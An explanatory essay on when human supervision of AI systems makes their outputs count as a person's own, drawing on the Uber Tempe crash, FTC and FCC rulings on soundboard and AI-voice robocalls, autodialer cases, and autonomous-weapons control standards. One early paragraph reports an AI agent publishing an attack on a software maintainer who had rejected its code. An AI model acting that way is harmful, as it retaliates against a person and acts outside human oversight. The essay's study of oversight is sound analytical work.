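# When human supervision makes an AI system's outputs count as the human's own

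## What it means for a machine's output to be a person's own

Many organisations put a person beside an AI system: a clerk who approves its decisions, a doctor who reads its suggested diagnosis, a safety driver in a self-driving car. Lawmakers often require such a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law already shapes these arrangements, cites a list of over forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government decisions. The person's presence raises a problem of attribution. To attribute an output is to treat it as the act, statement or work of a particular person or organisation. If a machine composes a sentence and a person lets it through, it is unclear whether that person has said anything.

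### Four questions in one

The question "Whose output is it?" combines four questions. Classification concerns what kind of act took place in law, for instance whether a telephone call in which an operator plays recorded clips is a live call or a recorded one. Authorship concerns who determined the content. Liability concerns who must pay or be punished, and moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or credit, whatever a court decides. When someone writes and posts an insulting letter, the last three usually have the same answer, which is perhaps why people expect one answer to settle the rest. But the answers can differ even when no machine is involved. For example, an employer may have to pay for what an employee wrote.

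A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how widely the answers can differ. On 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. Authorities said Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone and looking down. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

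*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts the last seconds before impact, drawing on the accident report. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but did not warn Vasquez until 0.2 seconds before, which is roughly human reaction time. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

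The software determined the car's path, so authorship is fairly clear in this case. Criminal liability nevertheless fell on Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but she eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment instead and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Blame is harder to assign. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the main cause. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and the state's weak supervision of vehicle testing. Uber had deactivated the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the backup driver instead. These findings about causes don't settle who deserves blame, but they make it difficult to blame Vasquez alone.

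The same questions arise for speech. In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib who had rejected the agent's code. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* relays Shambaugh's account that no human user had pasted in the text. If so, no person wrote or approved the attack, though whether somebody should answer for it is a separate question.

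### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually classify supervision by whether the person is in the loop or on it. With a human in the loop, an output takes effect only if a person acts, for example by approving it. With a human on the loop, outputs take effect by default, but a person can stop or change them. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) base this distinction on a causal account and compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

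They place the border between the two between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. On the scale, this is one more increase in machine authority, but it also reverses the effect of the human's silence. If the supervisor falls asleep, the system halts at level five but carries out every suggestion at level six.

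Sources define these terms differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in a particular decision as "in the loop", even if that person is ineffective, whereas *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) requires some meaningful influence over the case. The narrower pair of definitions is more useful for attribution because it separates what happens if the person does nothing from whether the person does the job well.

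One person can also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routing, and in neither position for emergency braking. AI agents ask their users for approval while they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer, because the person who wanted the task done now also checks how the agent does it.

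None of this shows whether the supervision is real. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop, but Baum and Laux deny that this makes the clerk an overseer. Such supervision is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but has no real prospect of changing what the system does. Distinguishing it from genuine supervision requires further criteria.

### Six candidate criteria

**Latency** is the time between when a supervisor sees an output and when it takes effect. A supervisor can review an output long after it is produced and still change it, provided it hasn't taken effect. A bank's weekly reviewer can change any decision the bank has held for the review, but if the bank sends decisions out immediately, the reviewer can only affect later ones. Measuring latency takes some care, because a supervisor may be able to notice a problem before the system gives a warning. Vasquez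 had 0.2 seconds from the car's warning, but a driver watching the road might have seen Herzberg sooner.

**Veto power** is the authority and practical ability to stop an output before it takes effect. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires that the overseers of high-risk systems be able to override them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points to draft European Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of that class if the person cannot in fact overturn the output. A person who has this power may still fail to use it. Chiodo and colleagues list lack of courage, fatigue and automation bias among the causes of failure. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

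**Authorship**, as a criterion, means determining the content of an output rather than requesting, selecting or approving it. Chiodo and colleagues formally distinguish it from veto power using an idea from computability theory, a machine that pauses to consult an outside "oracle". They put the human in the oracle's place. A consultation counts as real only if different answers could lead the machine to different outputs, and halting with no output does not count as one of them. By this test, a person who can only stop the system has no influence on content, because they decide only whether the machine produces its output.

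Their example is a route planner. It might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, which gives the driver only a veto. It might let the driver choose among several routes, labelled "fastest" or "most fuel efficient". Or the driver might type "I want to visit my sibling" and answer a series of questions before the planner recommends the train. The driver's influence grows from one version to the next, but it also becomes harder to trace, because each answer changes what the planner does next and each question changes how the driver sees the trip. A person may therefore contribute most in the arrangement where nobody can show how much they contributed.

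**Workload**, the number of outputs one person supervises at once, can undermine supervision that looks adequate when each output is considered alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls in-the-loop approval the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. A possible example is the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where two men allegedly carried firearms past both AI scanners and human inspectors in April 2025. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the crowds and a high rate of false alarms may have worn the inspectors down, though this is conjecture.

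**Knowledge** covers what the supervisor understands about the system and the particular case. Chiodo and colleagues use the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris as an example, although it involved no AI. The alarm sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty, three days into the job, sent a guard to check, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than thirty minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. The two men had far more time than Vasquez did, but for most of it they did not know where to look.

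**Acceptance of responsibility**, the last candidate, means that a named person has agreed to answer for the output. It differs from blame that others assign afterwards. It also differs from review, since people can sign off on output they have not read.

Some of these criteria already appear together in the literature. Crootof and colleagues write that the human who makes the final decision might legitimately be held responsible if that person has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. Chiodo and colleagues cite similar conditions for effective oversight: understanding of the system, self-control, power to intervene and suitable intentions. Neither list includes authorship, which is reasonable because both concern the supervisor's fitness to answer for a result. A night editor, for example, can deserve blame for printing a libel that someone else wrote. The omission suggests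 that no single criterion will work for all four questions.

### Supervision as exemption and as burden

A human supervisor's presence can free an organisation from a legal rule, though it can also have the opposite effect. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, an American statute of 2016, software that advises a health professional is generally not regulated as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Crootof and colleagues describe how the developers of Sepsis Watch, a Duke University system that warns of sepsis, worked with officials to make sure that it qualified for this exemption. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", which also gives companies a reason to add a person. But under official guidance quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, oversight that is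 "just a token gesture" does not count.

Organisations have reasons to include a token human in an AI system. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that presents a system in the best light by mentioning a human in the loop. They argue that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, created an incentive for this because it excluded systems in which a human played a role. Their argument does not establish how often organisations act on such incentives. Crootof and colleagues say only that they "suspect" many humans in the loop are there to show that somebody has done something.

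Supervisors can also absorb the blame for what a system does. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest operator may protect the technology by taking the blame for behaviour over which that operator had limited control. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there used their power to override the automatic safety system, shutting off pumps it had started, and within two weeks a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, the substitute reading misled them, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters.

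A doctor's review may keep diagnostic software outside device regulation. If the doctor then follows a wrong suggestion, a court is more likely to hold the doctor liable than the developer, though Crootof and colleagues caution that the law is unsettled. Both results are defensible if the doctor can really check the software's reasoning. If the doctor can't, the developer avoids regulation and is less likely to be held liable, even though the doctor never really checked the software.

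### Eight sales calls

In a hypothetical sales office, an AI system conducts eight telephone calls at once, composing each utterance and speaking it in a synthetic voice. One operator watches all eight calls on a screen, where each utterance appears as text two seconds before the customer hears it. The operator can block an utterance during those two seconds. Otherwise, the system speaks it. The operator is therefore a human on the loop with a veto.

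If each call produces an utterance every ten seconds, an operator supervising eight calls has an average of 1.25 seconds for each utterance. With one call, the operator would have ten seconds, but could block the utterance only in the first two and could spend the other eight following the conversation. In general, *n* calls leave 10/*n* seconds per utterance. At five calls that equals the two-second window for blocking, and beyond five the workload is the tighter limit. These averages overstate the time available, since they assume that utterances arrive evenly spaced and that the operator loses no time switching between calls. When two utterances arrive together, the operator has two seconds to review both.

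Suppose the system quotes a customer a wrong price and the operator lets it pass. The operator did not write the sentence but could have stopped it. Those two facts leave out whether the operator knew the right price, and whether anyone in the office had agreed to take responsibility for what the system tells customers.

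## Telephone rulings on operators who play recordings or click to dial

In the United States, the first question about the eight sales calls would be whether they count as live or recorded, and the wrong price would come up only after that. A company generally needs the recipient's prior consent to call with a recorded or artificial voice. It can often call without consent if a live employee does the talking, though it must still respect the do-not-call list and the permitted calling hours. The company therefore has reason to argue that its calls are live because an operator supervises them. Telemarketers have made similar arguments about older technology since at least 2009, and agencies and courts have had to decide how much the operator's control matters.

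Two sets of federal rules apply. Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) in 1991, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues rules under it. Without consent, callers may not "make" a call to a mobile phone, or "initiate" a call to a home line, using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The Act separately restricts the use of autodialers, machines that dial numbers automatically, to call mobile phones. Recipients can sue. Jacob Howard, the plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit's *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), sought at least $500 for each violation.

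The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has its own Telemarketing Sales Rule, which covers only telemarketing. In 2008, the FTC amended the rule to bar most telemarketing calls that deliver a prerecorded message unless the recipient has agreed in writing.

### How a soundboard call works

Soundboard is telephone software that lets a live operator listen to a customer, choose recorded clips to play in reply, and break into the call to speak, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The National Law Review lists clips as short as "I understand", "exactly" and "yeah", along with a recorded statement that the agent is a real person using audio clips.

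The Soundboard Association, a trade group for companies that make or use the software, said that recordings deliver disclaimers accurately and allow people to work as agents even if an accent or disability makes them hard to understand on the telephone. It also said that an agent can take part in several calls at once.

As the association described it, this operator is in the loop for each reply, because the customer hears a clip only after the operator picks it. The operator usually hasn't written the clips, but choosing among many of them gives more influence over the conversation than approving or blocking a single sentence, as with Chiodo and colleagues' route planner.

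Software can reduce the operator's influence. Yodel Technologies supplied the soundboard for nearly 78 million calls selling home security systems for a company called NorthStar. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Prolific robocaller Yodel Technologies seeks exemption* (2019), Yodel's system used AI to "surface the best responses at the appropriate time". An operator who always plays the clip the software puts first does little more than approve it.

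### Two letters from FTC staff

Since 2003, the FTC's rules have required telemarketers to connect a customer to an agent within two seconds of the customer's greeting, which effectively ruled out campaigns consisting only of recordings. When the FTC adopted the 2008 amendment, it reasoned that a ringing telephone is disruptive in itself and that the intrusion is far worse when there is "no human being on the other end of the line". In a soundboard call, a human is on the line, but the customer may never hear that person's voice.

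Call Assistant LLC, a telemarketer that used soundboard, asked FTC staff in 2009 whether the amendment covered its calls. The company said its agents heard every word the customer spoke, decided what to say in response, and could interrupt any recording at any time.

Lois Greisman, an associate director at the FTC, replied on 11 September 2009. Greisman said the rule was meant to prevent robocalls (automated calls that play recordings), which turn the telephone from an instrument for conversation into a one-way device for advertising. Such calls have no "live agent who controls the content and continuity of what is said" in response to the customer. If Call Assistant's description was right, its agents did control both, and its customers were having a two-way conversation. Greisman concluded that the amendment did not prohibit the calls.

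This reasoning gives great weight to the operator's control. The operator can veto a recording by interrupting it, and is an author in a limited sense when choosing the reply. "Content" here can only mean the choice of clip, since the words already exist. Greisman also wrote that the letter's opinion applied only if the company's actual practices matched its description, and that it did not bind the Commission.

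Over the following years, the FTC received complaints about calls that did not fit the description. Customers reported getting inappropriate recorded answers, not reaching a live person when they asked for one, and being disconnected when they asked questions. Staff also found that some companies routinely had one agent hold separate conversations with several customers at once. These companies cited the 2009 letter as a defence when consumers sued them.

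The sources differ on what Call Assistant had told the staff about workload. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019) states that the company had described agents handling one call at a time. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the company's request never mentioned that agents would handle several calls at once. On either account, the staff had approved a form of supervision without knowing how many conversations each agent would supervise at once.

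On 10 November 2016 Greisman signed a second letter, which revoked the first with effect from May 2017. The 2009 letter was based on the assumption that soundboard was "a surrogate for the live agent's actual voice". Greisman argued that agents were instead using it to hold separate conversations with several people at once, which no one can do with their own voice. The second letter also argued that soundboard calls fall under the rule because they play prerecorded messages, and the rule covers any outbound telemarketing call that "delivers a prerecorded message".

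These arguments lead to different rules. If the problem is that agents handle several calls at once, limiting each agent to one call at a time would solve much of it. The argument from wording covers every soundboard call, even one in which the agent is handling no other calls and chooses each clip with care.

The industry had discussed a one-call limit with FTC staff. At a meeting in February 2016, a trade group's representative said that no call centre would use soundboard under such a limit, because the investment made business sense only if agents could handle more calls. The Soundboard Association argued instead that the FTC should punish the companies that misused the technology. Staff adopted neither approach and treated all outbound telemarketing by soundboard as robocalls. The rule still did not cover political calls, surveys, purely informational calls or calls that customers had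 placed.

The evidence for the reversal was uneven. Complaints cannot show what share of soundboard calls went badly, because customers who had an ordinary conversation had no reason to write to the FTC. The industry's admissions are stronger evidence on workload. Representatives acknowledged that companies frequently used soundboard to let one agent handle several calls, and the remark about costs suggests that many bought it for this reason.

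### What the Soundboard Association courts decided

The association sued in January 2017, arguing that FTC staff had in effect made a new rule without the required public notice and comment. It also argued that the robocall rule restricted speech based on its content, because charities could play recordings to previous donors without written consent but needed that consent for potential new donors. Neither argument had much to do with what operators do.

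In *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both claims. It held that the 2016 letter was final enough for a court to review, but that staff did not need to invite comments first because the letter only interpreted an existing rule. The court also held that the exception for previous donors did not depend on the content of the speech, and that the restrictions were a reasonable way to protect privacy. In a footnote, the judge declined to consider whether the change of position was arbitrary because the association had not made that claim.

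The following year the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, vacated this decision and dismissed the case on a narrower ground. Courts can review only "final agency action", and the judges held that the staff letter was not final because it did not bind the commissioners, who had never considered the question, and the association could still ask them for an opinion. Judge Millett dissented, partly because the FTC's regulations offered no way to appeal a staff opinion.

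The majority commented in passing on operators handling several calls at once. The judges wrote that the 2009 letter had never approved this practice, so companies could not reasonably have relied on the letter for that. They added that the practice might have been impermissible even under the 2009 interpretation.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2019 (Mauro and Coyle, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*, 2019), so the litigation ended without any court deciding whether an operator's choice of clips makes a call live. After the appeal, the FTC (2018) repeated in a notice to businesses that its staff regarded soundboard calls as robocalls.

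### The FCC on soundboards and AI voices

The FCC faced the same question under the TCPA, which is worded slightly differently. Early in 2019, NorthStar petitioned the agency to rule that soundboard does not use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message, because a live agent has to play many short recordings instead of one continuous message. NorthStar also made a fallback request that would have made workload part of the legal test. It asked for the same ruling where the agent handles only one call at a time, according to *FCC Solicits Comments on NorthStar Soundboard Technology Petition*.

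In July of that year, while the petition was pending, a federal court in Oklahoma held in *Braver v. NorthStar* that the soundboard calls required consent. It found both Yodel and NorthStar liable for making the calls without consent. Yodel then filed its own petition, which included a request for a retroactive waiver.

The FCC's consumer bureau denied both petitions in December 2020. The bureau ruled that a caller needs consent if a recorded voice initiates the call, "even if a live agent controls the initial artificial or prerecorded voice message". The notice *FCC Declaratory Ruling Reaffirms Consent Standards for Soundboard Technology* reproduces this passage. The bureau's reasoning resembles the textual argument in the FTC staff's second letter. The statute restricts recordings, and the recipient still hears a recording even if a soundboard agent controls it and is limited to one call.

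The FCC applied the same reasoning to AI in February 2024, weeks after voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the agency confirmed that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA "because a person is not speaking them". It also refused any exception for "technologies that purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent". Attorneys general from 26 states had asked for a ruling that covered every AI-generated voice.

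The refusal concerned systems that replace the live agent, and the FCC did not consider a setup like the sales office, where a live operator watches an AI system talk. But it cited the soundboard ruling and found that that ruling's rationale also applied to AI voices. Since an agent who chooses every clip does not make a recorded call live, an operator who merely fails to block a sentence is very unlikely to make an AI call live.

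### Clicking to dial

Under the same statute's autodialer rules, a much smaller human contribution was enough. The TCPA defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. For years the FCC read this broadly enough to cover some machines that dial from a company's customer list. It considered an autodialer's basic function to be the capacity to dial numbers without human intervention. Companies that wanted to call long lists of mobile numbers therefore had a reason to involve a person in the dialling.

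In one product of this kind, the software chose the next number from the company's list, and a "clicker agent" clicked to launch the call. If somebody answered, the system passed the call to a different employee, who did all the talking.

In *Collins v. National Student Loan Program* (2018), the plaintiff argued before a federal court in New Jersey that this click was meaningless because clicker agents exercised no judgement about whom to call and could not skip a number. The court still held that the system was not an autodialer. A federal court in California reached the same result in *Meier v. Allied Interstate* (2020).

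The courts accepted the click because they were asking whether the equipment could dial without a human being, and no call went out until somebody clicked. The category covered machines that dial by themselves, so any human action that the machine had to wait for took a call outside it. The courts did not require the kind of human judgement that weapons standards demand, so it made no difference whether the person had thought about the number, had any reason to refuse it, or could have replaced it with another.

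The clicker agents met few of the criteria for genuine supervision. They authored nothing and knew little about the person they were calling. If the plaintiff in *Collins* was right, they could block a call only by not clicking, which would have held up the whole list. Yet their involvement changed the legal classification of the call, while that of soundboard operators, who listened to the customer and chose the replies, did not. The two outcomes are consistent under the statute, because its restriction on recorded voices concerns what the recipient hears and its autodialer restriction concerns how the machine dials. But together they give more legal weight to the clicker agents' involvement, which was the less meaningful contribution.

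The Supreme Court made the question about clicks largely moot in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid received texts warning of attempts to log in to a Facebook account, although he had never had one. He argued that Facebook's system was an autodialer because it stored numbers and dialled them automatically. The Court held that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. A system that texts particular numbers linked to particular accounts does not qualify.

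Duguid had also suggested that human intervention could distinguish autodialers from ordinary mobile phones. The justices rejected this in a footnote. They reasoned that all devices need some human intervention, and declined to make courts decide "how much automation is too much".

After that decision, a company calling from a customer list usually did not need clicker agents, because its equipment was not an autodialer even if it dialled every number without human help. Some plaintiffs argued that a system still qualified if it used a random generator to set the order in which it called the numbers on a list. The law firm Manatt describes a case in which the court rejected this argument, as had most courts that considered it.

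The decision did not change the restriction on recorded and artificial voices. The justices noted in a footnote that this restriction applies whatever technology the caller uses to dial. A company can therefore have a machine dial its whole customer list, but it generally needs consent if the calls use a recorded or artificial voice.

### How the call begins

Federal trial courts long treated the FCC's orders on the TCPA as binding. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unsolicited fax advertising, that those orders do not bind them. Trial courts now interpret the statute for themselves and give the agency's reading "appropriate respect", in the words of the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025). Steptoe's *The Supreme Court Makes Clear That District Courts Are Not Bound* (2025)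 warned that the decision could upend years of precedent.

The Fifth Circuit has already used this freedom to set aside the FCC's written consent requirement for telemarketing calls. It held that the TCPA does not require written consent for these calls, so the FCC had no authority to demand it, as Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* reports. The FTC's separate rule still requires telemarketers to get written consent for recorded calls.

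The FCC's 2020 and 2024 rulings therefore carry less weight than they did, but parts of them have support elsewhere. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding voice "originated by artificial intelligence", and the FCC quoted this in its 2024 ruling. So courts seem likely to keep treating AI voices as artificial. Recent decisions have depended on a different part of the statute, the words "make" and "initiate".

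In *Moore v. Farmers Group* (October 2025), a live operator called and spoke to the plaintiff, then tried to transfer the call. A recording then announced that the number was on the do-not-call list and must not be transferred. The plaintiff argued that a recording at any point in a call brings the call under the statute. The federal court in Illinois disagreed, because to make a call ordinarily means to dial, place or initiate it, and a live operator had done that. Burr's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* quotes the court's observation that the recording had stopped the kind of unwanted telemarketing the statute was aimed at, which makes *Moore* an unusually easy case for the defendant.

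The Ninth Circuit adopted the same reading in January 2026. Shortly before the 2020 election, the Republican National Committee sent Howard a text message with a video of Ivanka Trump. The video downloaded automatically, but Howard had to tap it to hear anything. The judges accepted that a text message is a "call" and that the video contained a prerecorded voice. But they held that the statute restricts such voices only when they are used to begin a call, and this call began with silent text and a picture.

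The majority supported this reading with two examples. A live caller might ask whether the recipient is willing to hear a recorded message, or an employee might place a live call and later put the customer on hold, where recorded announcements play. If the statute covered every use of a recorded voice during a call, the second practice could be unlawful, and so could playing hold music that includes singing. The majority thought Congress wanted to spare people the nuisance of answering the telephone and immediately hearing a machine, which happens in neither example.

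Judge Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the statute forbids making any call "using" a recorded voice and that the majority had added a requirement that the call begin with one. EPIC, a privacy organisation that had filed a brief on Howard's side, objected to the ruling in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026). Backman and Taub (2026), in *"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback*, wrote that the ruling appeared to be the first federal appeals decision to draw the line so clearly.

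The majority has the stronger argument about hold messages, which would be hard to defend under the dissent's reading. But if only the beginning of a call counts, as the majority holds, a caller can follow a few seconds of live speech with any amount of recorded speech. The judges did not discuss this awkward result.

### A call that a person opens and an AI voice continues

None of these decisions concerned an AI voice that takes over from a person, so the classifications below, which cover four ways of running the sales office, are inferences from them. In all four, the company calls customers without their consent. The classifications seem the most likely ones under the TCPA if other courts follow the Ninth Circuit.

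| How the company runs the call | Who determines the words | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| An AI voice opens the call, and an operator can block each sentence | The AI system | Artificial voice, consent needed |
| An operator types every sentence, and a synthetic voice speaks it from the start | The operator | Artificial voice, consent needed |
| An operator greets the customer, and an AI voice then takes over without supervision | The AI system, after the greeting | Probably outside the restriction |
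| An operator reads aloud sentences that an AI system composes | The AI system | Live call |

By the FCC's reasoning, the voice is artificial when an operator types every sentence, because no person is speaking, even though the operator is the author of the whole conversation. A call is live if the operator reads from the screen, even if the operator contributes nothing except a voice. In all four cases, time to review and power to veto make no difference to the result.

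The FCC has shown some awareness that synthetic voices can serve a human speaker. In August 2024 it proposed defining "AI-generated calls" to cover calls that use AI to generate voice or text, and requiring callers to disclose them. It also asked for comments on protecting uses of AI that help people with disabilities use the telephone, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Proposes First-of-Their-Kind TCPA Rules for AI-Generated Robocalls and Robotexts*. A person who cannot speak and types into a voice synthesiser is in much the same position as the typing operator, so it would be odd to call that person's conversation a robocall.

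The greeting followed by an AI voice is the least certain of the four. The wording of the Ninth Circuit's holding seems to exempt it, since a live person began the call. But an exemption fits less well with the court's account of the statute's purpose. In the court's example, the live caller asks whether the recipient is willing to hear a recording, and the recipient can refuse. An employee who greets a customer and then switches to a synthetic voice offers no such choice. If the voice is a clone of the employee's, the customer may not notice the change. A court could reasonably treat a one-word greeting as a pretence, but it would have to find a basis for that in the statute's text.

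The handover might also count as a new call. The plaintiff in *Moore* made a similar argument, that the attempted transfer was a second call within the first. The court rejected it on the facts, because the recording had prevented the transfer. The argument would be stronger if an employee did transfer a customer to an AI system and the first thing the customer then heard was an artificial voice.

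Other courts may not follow the Ninth Circuit. Its decision binds federal trial courts only in its own region, and the FCC's 2024 ruling uses broader language, requiring consent before a call that "utilizes" an AI-generated voice. The FTC's rule applies to a telemarketing call that "delivers" a prerecorded message, and that wording does not obviously depend on when in the call the message plays. A soundboard operator who greets the person live and then switches to clips might therefore avoid violating the TCPA but still break the FTC's rule. It is less clear whether the FTC's rule covers speech that an AI system composes during the call, because the rule refers to prerecorded messages and does not mention artificial voices.

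### Why a robocall can still be a person's own speech

All these rulings classify types of calls, but they don't establish that only live calls contain a person's own speech. The video in Howard's text message was a recording of Ivanka Trump, and nobody in the case suggested that a prerecorded voice made the words someone else's. The Republican National Committee had sent the message, whether or not it needed Howard's consent.

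FCC rules require each artificial or prerecorded message to begin by identifying the business, individual or other entity "responsible for initiating the call". This applies to a company even if no employee spoke. In the Oklahoma case, the court held the companies liable for calling without consent, so it did not have to decide whether the words in each clip belonged to the operator who played it, the person who recorded it, or the company.

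FTC staff came closest to addressing whose speech a recording is when they described soundboard as a surrogate for the agent's voice. If a clip stands in for the agent's voice, the agent is presumably making the statements in it. But staff used the idea only to decide whether the robocall rule applied, and never considered whether an agent would be responsible for a false statement in a clip. The clicker cases are even further from addressing whose speech it was, because the person whose click counted was not the person who spoke.

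If the AI system in the sales office quotes a customer the wrong price, the telephone rules can determine whether the company needed permission to call, but not whether it must honour the price or whether the operator who had two seconds to block the quote deserves any blame.

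## Weapons standards on human judgement, compared with the telephone rules

Standards for autonomous weapons address who answers for the result when a machine acts under a person's supervision, a question the telephone rules leave open. Suppose a weapon that picks its own targets malfunctions and strikes a bus full of civilians. The commander who sent it did not choose the bus, and the operator may have had no sign that anything was wrong. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, call this danger an "accountability gap". It is an example of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

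Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The talks have featured three competing standards for human involvement. The United States favours "appropriate levels of human judgment", campaigners want "meaningful human control", and a draft from the talks uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

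### The American directive

The American formula comes from Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Defense Department policy. Sari (2026), in a paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, cites the updated version of 25 January 2023. American negotiators were still relying on the directive in spring 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. According to the article, in practice they must be able to understand the system, intervene, and override it when necessary. The directive also requires realistic testing and legal reviews.

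The word "appropriate" is deliberately open. The amount of judgement required can vary with the weapon, the mission, and even the function within one weapon. A defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition, which circles until it finds something to strike, over a city. In one of the article's examples, a destroyer in the Red Sea launches a loitering munition towards a suspected hostile vessel. The munition identifies and tracks the vessel, but an operator must make a judgement before authorising the attack.

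That operator is in the loop, but the formula does not require this for every other weapon. It also sets no minimum for how long an operator must look at a target or what the operator must know about it.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, an advocacy group, first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy. It had become a major theme by the first Geneva talks, in May 2014. Many of its supporters wanted a ban on autonomous weapons and thought such weapons were unlikely to meet the requirement.

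Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, tried to work out what the phrase would have to mean. They examined what its advocates had said and how people control the weapons they already have, and arrived at three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to make sure that their action is lawful.
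3. Designers have built and tested the weapon so that people can control it effectively, and its operators have the proper training.

None of these conditions sets a minimum time. One of the paper's examples is a fighter pilot who may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers to make the decision, and computers then guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful human control. In Gaza, by contrast, operators using AI-assisted targeting reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target, and the Lieber Institute article describes the process as often little more than a rubber stamp. If both judgements are right, the number of seconds can't explain the difference. The pilot is dealing with one engagement, while the operators had a list of tens of thousands of people.

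People who use the phrase "meaningful human control" disagree about what it would add to existing law. Some think it adds no new duty and only describes how to design and use weapons so that soldiers can obey the laws of war. Others think a weapon that satisfies every existing rule should still be illegal if nobody has meaningful control over it. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain in that case. One answer is that a weapon that is lawful when it works can malfunction, and then nobody may be accountable for the deaths. Another is that weighing civilian lives against a military advantage is a moral judgement, which people ought to make even if a machine could get it right.

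A common complaint is that "meaningful" is too vague. Horowitz and Scharre, who do not oppose the idea, warn that without a definition the phrase could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and that it shifts the argument to what counts as meaningful. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to "appropriate". The three conditions reduce the vagueness, but somebody still has to decide how much information is sufficient.

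### The draft of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which negotiates in Geneva, produced a more detailed list. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, states that context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Every part of the text was provisional until states agreed on the whole.

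The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. People therefore have to exercise their control before the individual attack, by limiting what the weapon may do, or afterwards, by stopping it.

Most of the measures set limits on the weapon. States should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own. A human should assess the legal obligations. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during use. States should also train operators, give them interfaces they can understand, and guard against automation bias.

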